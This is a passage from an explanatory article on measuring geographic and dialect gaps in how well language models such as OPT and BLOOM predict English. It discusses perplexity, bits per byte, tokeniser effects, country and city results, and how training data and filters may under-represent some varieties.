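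The earlier invented sentence about the late matatu totalled 18 bits over four tokens, with 10 of those bits for "matatu". Its perplexity was 22.6, against 5.7 for the sentence about the bus. A tokeniser without an entry for "matatu" might split the word into three pieces. If those pieces total 10 bits, the sentence still has 18 bits, but over six tokens, and its perplexity falls to 8. Most of the gap between the two sentences disappears, even though the model is no better at predicting the local word.

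Dividing by the number of tokens can even reverse the ranking of two texts. Suppose two people write the same message in two varieties of English. The first version takes 12 tokens with a total surprise of 48 nats, and the second takes 16 tokens with a total of 56. The second version has the higher total but the lower perplexity, because it averages 3.5 nats per token and the first averages 4.

| | First version | Second version |
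|---|---|---|
| Total surprise (nats) | 48 | 56 |
| Tokens | 12 | 16 |
| Cross-entropy (nats per token) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 33 |

The second version has a much lower perplexity than the first, although its total surprise is 17% higher. Its tokeniser splits the text into many more tokens, so the average surprise per token is lower.

Extra tokens don't always lower perplexity. An unfamiliar spelling may break into fragments that are all hard to predict, while a familiar word with an unusual ending may break into one hard piece and two easy ones. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) compared older Italian sentences with modern versions. In two datasets the older text took 25–30% more tokens, but the changes in perplexity differed sharply between the two. A single adjustment for token counts therefore can't correct the scores.

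*The Dialect Tax* reports that some varieties of English take more tokens than standard American English and others, including Indian English, take fewer. The bias could therefore make perplexity too high or too low for the populations in the airport study. For the same total surprise, fewer tokens give a higher perplexity, so a per-token score may exaggerate how badly a model fits Indian English.

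### Bits per byte as an alternative

Bits per byte removes some of the obstacles to comparing models' scores. Researchers can calculate it from an existing perplexity if they have kept the token and byte counts, because the logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) derives the same conversion for characters.

If both versions of the message are 60 bytes long, they score 1.15 and 1.35 bits per byte, which correctly ranks the second as harder. But varieties also differ in how many letters they use to spell the same message. If the second version were 72 bytes long, it would score 1.12 and look easier again, because bits per byte divides by the length of the spelling instead of the number of tokens.

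Bits per byte is an absolute measure, unlike a z-score. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, OPT's largest model scored 1.506 bits per byte on tweets associated with white users and 2.114 on tweets associated with African American users, which is 40% more. If a later model scored 1.4 and 1.7, the gap would have narrowed, but z-scores could easily fail to show this.

Bits per byte depends partly on the tokeniser, although researchers often describe it as independent, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it for that reason, along with perplexity per byte and per word. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed this dependence by testing models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. All such models would score the same if the tokeniser had no effect. But on English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries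 scored best, and two tokenisers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits but the text needs fewer tokens, and these two effects don't cancel out.

The same reasoning applies to populations. An untrained model with 50,000 vocabulary entries needs 15.6 bits to encode any token. Its perplexity is therefore 50,000 for every text, with no population skew. But if the two versions of the message are both 60 bytes long, it scores 3.1 bits per byte on the first and 4.2 on the second. The tokeniser causes the whole gap. This difference belongs in the measurement for someone who has to use the system as it is, because the tokeniser is part of the system, but it is a distortion for someone who wants to know what the model learned from its training text.

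Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can avoid such choices. They list three properties that a researcher might want:

- for a given tokeniser, only the true probabilities of the text earn the best expected score
- two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score
- untrained models tie, whatever their tokenisers

Untrained models with different tokenisers make different predictions, because a vocabulary built from English makes common English strings more probable even when every token is equally likely. A metric with the first two properties depends only on a system's predictions and distinguishes between different predictions, so it can't also give these untrained models equal scores. Bits per byte scores them differently. Subtracting each tokeniser's untrained score would make them equal, but the result would measure how much training had changed each model's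 score from its own starting point.

### Which question each scale answers

The table uses the three imaginary models to show how the scales differ. It gives the gap between south and north on each scale, assuming that model A's tokens average 4.5 bytes in every region and that the two regions' samples are equally long.

| Measure of the gap | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
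| Difference in perplexity | 9.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 | How many more equally likely options per token? |
| Difference in z-score | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | How far apart are the regions, relative to the spread of all samples? |
| Difference in log-perplexity | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 | How much more surprise per token, in nats? |
| Ratio of perplexities | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.22 | How many times as many equally likely options per token? |
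| Difference in bits per byte | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | How many more bits for each byte of text? |
| Ratio of total surprise | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.06 | How much more surprising is the whole text? |

Only bits per byte and the ratio of total surprise give the same gap for A and B and a smaller one for C. The difference in log-perplexity and the ratio of perplexities contain the same information, since the ratio is the exponential of the difference. Both work well for comparing a small and a large OPT model, which share a tokeniser, but less well for comparing OPT with BLOOM.

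The ratio of total surprise is most useful when the two texts have the same meaning, because differences in length should then count towards the result. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, calculated this ratio and several other scores for small models they had trained on United Nations documents in six languages, using translations of the same sentences. French had a lower loss per token than English, but its total surprise was noticeably the highest of the six languages because the French translations were long. When measured in bits per character, Chinese was the outlier instead, because Chinese text has few characters.

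The same meaning can also be worded in several ways, and no choice of scale removes that problem. Poelman and de Lhoneux compared the scores of about 2,000 English sentences with those of four German versions of each. For about half of the sentences, some German versions scored higher than the English and others scored lower. By picking the easiest or the hardest German versions, the researchers could make German look easier or harder to predict than English. Wording may matter just as much in a comparison of two varieties of English.

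*How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* calculates a ratio of perplexities for each pair of sentences and then averages the ratios. This limits the influence of any one pair when a few sentences have extreme scores.

Ranking populations from best to worst fitted gives their order but not the distance between them. Two cities next to each other in the ranking might have almost equal scores or very different ones. The ranks of individual samples are the same for perplexity, log-perplexity and z-scores, and an outlier can't distort them much.

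Poelman and de Lhoneux also use ranks in another way. At each position in a text, they find the correct token's rank among the model's predictions. They then average the reciprocals of those ranks, so that first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and so on. This score comes closer to measuring whether the model would have guessed the right token. It ignores confidence, so a correct token ranked first counts fully whether its probability was 0.9 or 0.02. It also still depends on how the tokeniser divides the text.

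Z-scores do not show whether a new model has narrowed the gap between populations. The most direct way to find out is to compare the old and new models on the same text from one population, then repeat the comparison for another. Marin, an open project for developing language models, has a tool for the first step called *perplexity gap analysis*. It assigns each model's token losses to the bytes of the original documents and reports the difference between the models in bits per byte. Suppose a new model improves on an old one by 0.10 bits per byte on tweets from Chicago and by 0.15 on tweets from Chennai. The gap between the two cities has then narrowed by 0.05 bits per byte. This result does not depend on which tokenisers the models use or how many other cities are in the sample.

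## Which populations the models fitted best

American tweets were the easiest for both model families to predict, followed closely by British and Canadian tweets. Tweets from India, Malaysia and the Philippines were among the hardest. Dunn and colleagues list averages for 22 of their 130 countries under OPT 2.7B and BLOOM 3B, the largest model they tested in each family.

### Country averages

The table sorts the 22 countries by the mean of their two z-scores. Zero is a model's average over all sub-corpora, and a lower score means a better fit.

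| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 |
| Ireland | −0.61 | −0.73 |
| New Zealand | −0.20 | −0.46 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| China | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Russia | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| South Africa | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Tanzania | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.16 | 0.19 |
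| Netherlands | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Nepal | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Japan | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| France | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Bangladesh | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

The average scores for the United States and India are 2.23 standard deviations apart under OPT and 2.14 under BLOOM. If sub-corpus scores were normally distributed, a sub-corpus at the American average would be easier for OPT than about 88% of all sub-corpora, and one at the Indian average would be harder than about 86%. The paper gives only standardised scores, so the gap in bits or raw perplexity is unclear.

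The models fitted Australia and New Zealand only slightly better than average, although most people in both countries speak English as their first language. A map of BLOOM 3B's country averages shows a better fit for Argentina, Spain and Mongolia than for Australia. Mexico is in the best-fitted group with the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, but the paper gives no figure for it.

The Mexican result describes whoever tweets in English near Mexican airports, which may include many American visitors and residents who write mainly for American readers. Australia's score is unlikely to be due to a few unusual cities or too little data, because its 15 places have similar averages and places in Oceania have about 290 sub-corpora each.

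The two models' results differ most for Pakistan. OPT fits it about as well as Russia, but under BLOOM only India, Malaysia and the Philippines have a worse fit among the 22 populations. The Philippines also scores about half a standard deviation worse under BLOOM than under OPT, while the Netherlands and France score better by about the same amount. The results therefore agree much more closely at the two ends of the table than in the middle.

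### Cities and regions

Dunn and colleagues mapped the 100 best-fitted and 100 worst-fitted cities for each of two models, OPT and BLOOM, leaving out cities with fewer than 10 sub-corpora. Most of the best-fitted cities were in North America, and several places in the middle and southwest of the United States were among those with the very lowest perplexity. Most of the worst-fitted cities were in India and Southeast Asia. The models' maps largely matched, except that OPT also had some European cities among its worst-fitted.

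The study covered only 96 places in its North American region, so probably more than half of them were among the 100 best-fitted cities in the world. Few Russian or Brazilian cities could have appeared on either map, because places in those countries averaged only about four sub-corpora each.

A plot of every place's average under OPT 2.7B shows the same regional pattern. North American places consistently score better than the global average, and most South Asian places score worse. Western Europe has many places on each side of the average.

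The researchers plotted all the OPT scores from five American and five Indian cities. OPT fitted the American cities better, and samples from the same American city resembled one another more than samples from the same Indian city did. Raleigh, North Carolina, had a higher perplexity than the other four American cities, but this difference was small compared with the one between the two countries.

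### Spread within countries

To measure how evenly a model fits a country, Dunn and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the average scores of the places sampled there. A small value means the model fits those places about equally well or badly. These are the five countries they list with the most even fit and the five with the least even fit.

| Country | Places | Standard deviation between places |
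|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26 | 0.19 |
| Australia | 15 | 0.22 |
| Nigeria | 11 | 0.27 |
| Canada | 24 | 0.31 |
| Germany | 19 | 0.34 |
| Thailand | 13 | 1.09 |
| Colombia | 17 | 1.10 |
| Ireland | 13 | 1.16 |
| India | 54 | 1.29 |
| Indonesia | 25 | 1.96 |

The paper doesn't specify which model these figures come from, but combining them with OPT's country averages gives a rough idea of what they mean. If the places in each country followed a normal distribution, about two-thirds of British places would score between −1.03 and −0.65. In India, the same share would score between −0.23 and 2.35, and about a fifth of places would have a better fit than the global average. So although the models fit Indian English badly on average, that average is a poor guide to any one Indian city.

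The models don't always fit the most even countries best. Nigeria is one of the most even countries on the list, but both models fit it slightly worse than average.

The standard deviation over all the study's sub-corpora is set to 1, so the averages for Indonesian places are spread almost twice as widely as single samples from the whole world. A few extreme Indonesian places can produce this spread while barely affecting the global figure, because all of Southeast Asia supplied only about 5% of the sub-corpora. The models probably fitted these places very badly, since perplexity has a minimum but no maximum. The cause could be unusual local English or Indonesian text that the language identifiers misclassified as English.

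One extreme place can also make an otherwise even country look varied. Dunn and colleagues mention Ireland as an exception to their finding that wealthy Western countries tend to be more even. But Ireland's figure would still be 1.16 if 12 of its 13 places had identical averages and the last was 4.2 standard deviations higher. A median, or a list of the places' scores, would show whether Ireland has a broad mix of well-fitted and badly fitted places.

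Sampling noise also adds to the spread. An average over four sub-corpora is about five times as noisy as an average over 100, so countries that include places with few sub-corpora will tend to look less even than they are.

Another of the study's maps shows how much BLOOM 3B's perplexity varies across all of a country's sub-corpora, rather than across its city averages. China, India and the Middle East vary most, and Canada, Brazil and Australia vary little. This measure combines differences between cities with differences between samples from the same city, so a country could score high even if all its cities had the same average.

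Dunn and colleagues conclude that, in the more varied countries, the models represent some parts of the population better than others. The samples record only where people posted, so they can't be used to identify those parts by age, class or education. They also can't be used to compare cities with the countryside, because every sample comes from within 25 km of an airport.

### Agreement between the models

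The researchers calculated the correlation between the scores of each pair of their six models. The correlations ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 within the OPT family and were mostly in the upper 0.80s between OPT and BLOOM. A correlation of 0.88 means that a straight-line prediction from one model's scores would account for about 77% of the variance in the other's.

Only BLOOM's smallest model, with 560 million parameters, had scores that differed from those of every other model, including the two larger BLOOM models. Small size alone can't explain this, because the scores of the even smaller OPT 350M agreed closely with those of the rest of its family. BLOOM's smallest model may have had too little capacity for its 46 languages. The 250,680 entries in its vocabulary use 1,024 parameters each, or about 257 million in total, which leaves only about 300 million for everything else.

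Dunn and colleagues infer that neither model size nor the choice of training data changes the overall skew. Their evidence on size covers a narrow range, since the largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters and both model families extend to about 175 billion. Their correlations also don't measure the size of a gap, so they can't show whether the larger models had narrowed it.

Across the 22 countries in the first table, the country averages for OPT and BLOOM have a correlation of 0.90. Without the four best-fitted countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland) and the three worst-fitted, the correlation falls to about 0.46. Some drop is expected, because removing extremes tends to lower a correlation. Still, the order of the middle countries depends heavily on the model. Pakistan, for instance, fits better than the Netherlands under OPT but much worse under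 BLOOM.

The high correlations make it unlikely that the skew is an accident of a single training run, since models from two organisations share it. The study chose models with similar architectures. Four of the six have 24 layers, and the other two have 30 and 32. The researchers therefore expected any difference between the families to come from their training data, although the families also use different tokenisers.

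But agreement between models doesn't show why they agree. OPT and BLOOM were trained on different collections of text, though both collections relied heavily on digital sources. If Americans wrote a large share of the English in each collection, both models would learn American usage best. The models would then agree because their training data had the same skew, which came from the same part of the internet.

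The correlation would also be high if some cities' tweets were harder to predict. Suppose two models learned from separate collections, each with equal amounts of English from every country. If tweets from one city contained more typing errors, rare names and words from other languages, both models would still give them a high perplexity.

Dunn and colleagues are more confident about the cause in their conference slides than in their paper. In the paper, they name the geography of the training data as one potential cause, but note that nobody knows what that geography is. In the slides, they conclude outright that geographic skew in training corpora persists in the trained models. The correlations fit that conclusion, but they don't establish it.

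### Whether new samples give the same scores

A city's score could also depend on which tweets happened to enter its sub-corpora. To test this, Dunn and colleagues took the 153 places with more than 150 sub-corpora and divided each place's sub-corpora into two groups by time period. They compared the two groups' averages with a t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

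For OPT 2.7B, the two periods differed significantly in five places: Hong Kong, Karachi, Lahore, Düsseldorf and south London. For BLOOM 3B they differed in four: Kabul, Lahore, Düsseldorf and Tbilisi. The paper's summary figure, 97.4% of places with no significant difference, matches the result for BLOOM. The figure for OPT is 96.7%.

At the usual 5% threshold, about 7.7 of 153 places would show a significant difference even if nothing had changed in any of them, and both models had fewer. With 153 independent tests, chance would produce five or fewer significant results about 22% of the time, so the low count isn't suspicious. Dunn and colleagues suggest that most of the places that differed have under-represented populations or lie in border areas, but chance alone could explain the results. Lahore and Düsseldorf appear on both models' lists, but this is only weak evidence of a real change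 there because the models scored the same tweets and usually agree.

A test that finds no difference between periods may have missed a small one. With about 75 sub-corpora in each period, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.46 standard deviations, based on the spread of samples from the same place. It would often miss smaller shifts. These could change the order of two countries with similar scores, such as Australia and New Zealand, but they are far too small to account for the gap between the United States and India.

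The test also covers only the best-sampled places, which excludes every city in Brazil and Russia.

The scores are therefore repeatable for well-sampled cities, but repeatability doesn't show that they measure how well a model fits the local population's English. If visitors wrote a third of Kabul's English tweets in both periods, or the language identifiers let through the same share of Urdu in Lahore each time, the scores from the two periods would agree but both would be misleading.

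### Earlier results on other text

Two years earlier, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also found gaps between varieties of English, using different text and scoring it in bits per byte. On the tweets grouped by race, every model tested did noticeably worse on the African American group. All models scored above 2.0 bits per byte on that group, and almost all scored below 1.9 on the white group.

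OPT's 175-billion-parameter version had the best overall fit to these tweets. It scored 1.506 bits per byte on the white group and 2.114 on the African American group, which is about 90 and 127 bits of surprise, respectively, for a 60-byte tweet.

These exact figures need some caution because Magnusson and colleagues, who reused the two sets of tweets, found an error in how the earlier benchmark had loaded them. Among other problems, it turned emojis into strings of hexadecimal codes. This changes both the total surprise and the number of bytes, so it could raise or lower the score. If one group used more emojis than the other, the error would also affect the gap between them. The agreement among the models doesn't rule this out, because they all scored the same faulty text. Emojis are unlikely to account for the whole 40% difference, but its third decimal place is not reliable.

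The benchmark compared national varieties using four regional parts of the International Corpus of English. The American texts tended to be easiest for all the models, followed closely by the East African texts. The Indian and Hong Kong texts were clearly harder. In the parts of the corpus that recorded gender, the models also did slightly but consistently worse on texts by women than on texts by men.

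The table sets these results beside the 2024 averages.

| Population | 2024 z-scores (OPT 2.7B, BLOOM 3B) | Fit to the International Corpus of English, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17, −1.01 | Best |
| East Africa | Kenya 0.21, 0.56; Tanzania 0.07, 0.15 | Slightly worse than the United States |
| India | 1.06, 1.13 | Clearly worse |
| Hong Kong | No separate average given | Clearly worse |

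In both studies, models fit American English better than Indian English. This is more informative than agreement between two models on the same tweets, because the 2022 benchmark's corpus doesn't rely on location tags or automatic language identification. Its texts average about 2,000 tokens, so the difficulty of predicting the first few words matters much less than in a tweet. The benchmark also included the largest OPT and BLOOM models, so the gap isn't confined to small models.

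The corpus's national teams did not all follow the common rules for marking up texts. The benchmark's researchers used only the cleanest parts and removed most of the markup, but kept the tags that show who is speaking. Some of the difference between countries could therefore come from how the teams transcribed conversations.

The studies differ more on East Africa. In the tweets, perplexity for Kenya and Tanzania is more than halfway from the United States' level to India's, whereas in the corpus East Africa's perplexity is close to that of the United States. The corpus's textbooks, newspapers and scripted speeches may vary less between countries than tweets do.

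Hong Kong might be another disagreement. The Hong Kong texts in the corpus had a clearly poor fit, while the 2024 study counts Hong Kong as part of China, whose average fit is slightly better than the global average. But China's average doesn't show how well the models fitted Hong Kong's tweets.

The United States has the best score of the 22 countries in the 2024 study, but the earlier benchmark showed a large racial gap between two groups of American tweets. A city such as Atlanta or Chicago can therefore have one of the best average scores in the world even if a model predicts the English of many residents much less well than that of others.

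### Evidence on newer models

OPT and BLOOM date from 2022, and the other models in the benchmark are no newer. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the geographic study on current models. Dunn and colleagues suggest that researchers could apply the method to other models, including closed ones, but this would require access to the probabilities those models assign to a given text.

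*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested newer models, including Llama 3 70B, on questions of time and place, and found no bias towards Western, richer or more densely populated countries. It also calculated the perplexity of place names as a rough measure of each model's familiarity with a location. The finding of no bias doesn't contradict the 2024 study, because a model may predict the name "Chennai" easily and still assign high perplexity to text written by people in Chennai.

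The closest evidence on newer models comes from Yang, who still found gaps between varieties of English in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. However, Yang compared matched versions of the same text rather than samples of local writing.

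## What might explain the pattern

A country's history with English explains the models' fit better than its population, wealth or air traffic does. But that history covers many differences, such as how many people grow up speaking English and how much they publish in it. Training data is a more direct possible explanation. Audits of training corpora support it for the United States, but they make India's poor fit harder to explain.

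### Kachru's circles of English

The linguist Braj Kachru grouped countries into three circles by how English spread to them. The inner circle is Britain and the countries where settlers brought the language, such as the United States and Australia. In outer-circle countries, such as India and Kenya, English arrived through imperial rule and often stayed in use in schools and government. In the expanding circle, which includes China and the Netherlands, people learn English as a common language for business and other international contacts.

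Dunn and colleagues sorted the 22 countries in their table this way, placing South Africa between the inner and outer circles. The averages below give every country equal weight and leave South Africa out.

| Circle | Countries | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 6 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
| Outer | 8 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Expanding | 7 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Both models fit all six inner-circle countries better than any other country in the table. A country's circle alone accounts for 64% of the variance in the country averages under OPT and 73% under BLOOM. Those percentages might be lower across all 130 countries in the study, since the table leaves out Mexico, Spain and other countries that BLOOM fits better than it fits Australia.

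The models fit the outer circle worst, even though English is more established there than in the expanding circle, so fit must depend on more than how established English is in a country. India, Malaysia and the Philippines account for much of this result. The other five outer-circle countries average 0.20 under OPT, about the same as the expanding circle, and 0.42 under BLOOM, which is still worse than the expanding circle.

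Dunn and colleagues mention the Netherlands as a wealthy, well-connected country with a better fit than many outer-circle countries. That is true of BLOOM, which fits the Netherlands better than all eight outer-circle countries, but OPT fits five of the eight better than it fits the Netherlands.

The outer circle's fit might be poor because people there often write English to one another, using local vocabulary and grammar and words from other local languages. Someone tweeting in English from Seoul or Moscow is more likely to be a visitor, or to be writing for foreigners in the English of textbooks and international media. The study didn't test this explanation. If it is right, tweets by people in Lahore or Manila should be harder to predict when they are written to neighbours than when they are written to strangers abroad.

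### Population, wealth and air travel

A country with more people might contribute more text to the web, and so to the training data. Dunn and colleagues plotted countries' average OPT scores against the logarithm of their populations and found no clear relationship. The fitted line sloped slightly towards a worse fit for larger countries, which they put down to the extreme size of China and India. (They describe both as having relatively poor fits, although China's average in their own table is slightly better than the global one.)

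They then tried GDP per head, expecting wealthier countries to have more internet access and therefore more influence on digital corpora. Again they found no clear relationship, and a single outlier produced the slight trend in favour of wealthier countries. Finally, they tested whether places with more international air travel had a better fit. For this they used all the local populations instead of country averages, and they found no real relationship either.

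These results make it unlikely that any one factor has a strong, simple effect. With one reliable score for each of 130 countries, a test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24. But the scores of countries with few sub-corpora are noisy, which can make a weak relationship harder to detect.

The air-travel test has many more data points, but places in the same country tend to have similar scores, so the 900 or so observations aren't independent. The passenger figures are also modelled estimates for 2010, and some busy airports are used mainly for changing planes.

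A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested each factor alone. The amount of English a country puts online is its population times the share of people who write online in English times how much each of them writes. Suppose one country has 200 million people, 2% of whom write online in English, and another has 5 million, 90% of whom do. The first has 40 times as many people but slightly fewer writers of English, 4 million compared with 4.5 million. A plot of fit against population would show no pattern here, even if the number of writers alone determined the fit.

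The same problem applies to wealth, since Japan, France and the Netherlands are rich but their residents write mostly in languages other than English. Wealth could still increase the supply of English text in countries where people mainly write in English, and a plot of every country could easily obscure this effect. A regression that includes population, wealth and the share of English speakers would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

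GDP per head may also be the wrong measure of wealth, since a small rich country can't produce much text. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) counted how often captions in five image collections mention each country. The counts closely followed countries' shares of world GDP, with an average rank correlation of 0.78. Correlations with population share, GDP per head, internet use and tourism were all weaker. People can write captions that mention a country without living there, so this is only indirect evidence about whose writing the collections contain. Total GDP also wouldn't explain the 2024 results very well, because India has one of the world's largest economies and one of the worst fits.

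The study also didn't test how similar each country's English is to the English that the models fit best. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) examined this kind of similarity for machine translation and speech recognition in several languages. The number of people who spoke a dialect was only weakly related to how well systems translated it. Systems did better on dialects whose vocabulary was closer to that of the best-served dialect, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.69 in two sets of translation results. If the same holds for English tweets, the models might fit Canadian tweets well because Canadians write much like Americans, regardless of Canada's population.

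### Are the differences arbitrary?

Dunn and colleagues conclude from their three tests that the skew is unpredictable, and they call the differences between populations "arbitrary fluctuations". They contrast these with systematic errors, which developers could correct systematically.

Calling the differences in fit arbitrary goes further than the tests support. They show that three factors, each taken alone, predict fit poorly, and there are many others. Arbitrary differences also wouldn't line up so well with Kachru's circles, or recur in two model families and in tweets from different periods. "Unexplained" would be more accurate, and is close to the paper's own conclusion that nobody yet knows why the models do better on some populations.

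A developer who knew only the circles could guess that Bangladesh needs more attention than Ireland, so the differences are not truly arbitrary. If they were, the developer would have to measure every population separately to find out which ones need attention.

### From good fit to training data

Dunn and colleagues suggest that their scores give some indication of where the models' training text came from. Training makes a model better at predicting similar text, so a low perplexity for a place suggests that the place supplied a lot of text. They put this cautiously, saying it holds to the extent that populations with more training text also get a better fit.

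Inferring a model's training data from its perplexity scores requires caution because differences in the scores can have other causes. Some populations' tweets may be harder to predict, whatever the model was trained on. Text from one place can also improve the fit to tweets from another. For example, a model trained only on American text would probably predict Canadian tweets quite well. A good fit is therefore evidence that the training data included text like a population's tweets, but that text may not have come from that population.

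The tokeniser is another possible cause, and model families can share one even when their training data differs. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared nine tokenisers on 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour". Most split the British forms into more pieces. StableLM 2, a model from a British developer, reuses GPT-4's vocabulary, so its tokeniser divided every word on the list the same way. If two models with the same tokeniser favoured the same populations, the tokeniser could be part of the reason. OPT and BLOOM have different tokenisers, so reuse can't explain why they agree, although both tokenisers could have acquired a similar bias from similar text.

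### Where English web text comes from

Counting the text from each country in a model's training data would avoid this backward reasoning. Nobody has published such counts for OPT or BLOOM, but researchers have examined other corpora from the same kinds of sources.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a filtered sample of English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The researchers looked up where the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen pages were located, and 51.3% were in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India, 1 in the Philippines, 0.6 in Pakistan and 0.3 in Nigeria. These four countries have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States, by the estimates the researchers used.

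*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used the same method on 100,000 pages from each of five corpora. Most of the pages were hosted in the United States, and most of the rest were hosted in other English-speaking countries.

A server's location is weak evidence of who wrote a page, because a blogger in Lagos may well rent space in an American data centre. Locating pages by server therefore probably exaggerates the American share. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) instead used national web address endings, such as ".ee" for Estonia, and notes that this under-represents the United States, where most sites use endings like ".com" that don't identify a country.

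Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from Common Crawl and labelled sites with the country that page mentioned most often. This gave them a country for 63% of the sites, whereas national web addresses would have covered only about 10%. In a manual check of 200 pages, the labels were about 91% accurate. The United States had the most websites, followed by the United Kingdom and then India, ahead of Canada and Australia.

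All of these methods find a large American share, which is consistent with the models' low perplexity on American tweets. India doesn't follow the pattern. C4 contains more than 50 times as many pages from Indian servers as from Pakistani ones, and more than 100 times as many as from Nigerian ones, yet both models fit Pakistan's and Nigeria's tweets better than India's. India also has more sites than Canada in AboutMe, but the models fit its tweets far worse.

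Differences in the kind of text could be part of the reason. About three-quarters of the sites in AboutMe belong to organisations, and a Bengaluru software company's page may have little in common with a tweet about a cricket match. India's share of the pages is also small for its population and covers many regional forms of English. Still, the number of pages from a country isn't enough to predict how well a model fits its tweets.

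Spelling is another way to measure the American share. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American spellings outnumbered British ones in all six corpora they examined, making up 73% in Wikipedia, 75% in C4 and 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of novels that was part of OPT's training data. They also tested ten models on pairs of sentences that differed only in a regional form. The British version was harder for all ten to predict, even when both versions had the same number of tokens.

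But spelling can't explain most of the population skew. Indian English largely follows British conventions, yet the models' average scores for India and the United Kingdom are about two standard deviations apart. The 25% of British spellings in C4 could just as easily come from India, Nigeria or Australia as from Britain.

### What quality filters remove

Most developers filter web text before training to remove spam, advertising and broken pages. Some filters compare each page with a collection that the developers regard as good writing. OpenAI trained its filter for GPT-3 to tell books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit apart from random web pages, and used it to favour pages that resembled the first group. The Pile, a public corpus that supplied part of OPT's training text, used a similar filter.

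Gururangan, Card and colleagues, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and tested it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to receive higher scores. Each effect was modest on its own. Average scores were about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. A school would score about 8 points higher if local homes cost eight times as much, the share of graduates was 34 points higher and the share of rural residents was 42 points lower.

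All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic often mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. A filter like this can favour wealthier writers without measuring wealth, because they write more often about subjects that newspapers and Wikipedia cover.

Another common filter, a set of rules about length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind used for its Gopher model, treats world regions more evenly. Lucy and colleagues found that these rules removed 30% of pages from South Asian sites and 26% from North American ones. That would reduce South Asia's share relative to North America's by only about 5%, far too little to explain the difference in fit. Language identifiers may remove more, since they can fail to recognize English from regions where pages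 often mix languages.

### African American Language in training corpora

The evidence is stronger for African American Language, called African American English in earlier sections. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for it, using a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets. The model gave it as the most likely label for 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.08% in the part of the Pile they could examine, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. The share was only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages that served as a baseline. By comparison, about 1.4% of the American tweets in the Blodgett team's collection came from users whom a stricter version of the criteria assigned to African American Language. Tweets and web documents are very different, but this suggests that the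 variety is much rarer in training corpora than on social media.

Filters can cause some of the shortage. The developers of C4 deleted every document that contained a word from a list of obscene and otherwise offensive terms. This removed about 8% of all documents, but about 37% of those that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

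The documents that remain are often a poor sample of how people write. Three native speakers of African American Language, all trained in linguistics, read 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of the variety in only 23% of the texts with the highest classifier scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of African American Language in C4 may therefore be even lower than the classifier's figures, although the classifier, which was trained on tweets, could also have missed some genuine examples.

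Of the texts in the filtered version of C4 that did contain such features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be human writing, and others were company posts that imitated Black slang. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes. An automated comparison found that about 12% of the documents labelled as African American Language in this version of C4 shared long word sequences with hip-hop lyrics.

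These findings make training data a plausible cause of the large racial gap in fit that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* found among American tweets. They also suggest that counting documents can mislead. Doubling the amount of this text by collecting more lyrics and advertising might do little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary posts by Black Americans.

### More data and better knowledge: the case of Spanish

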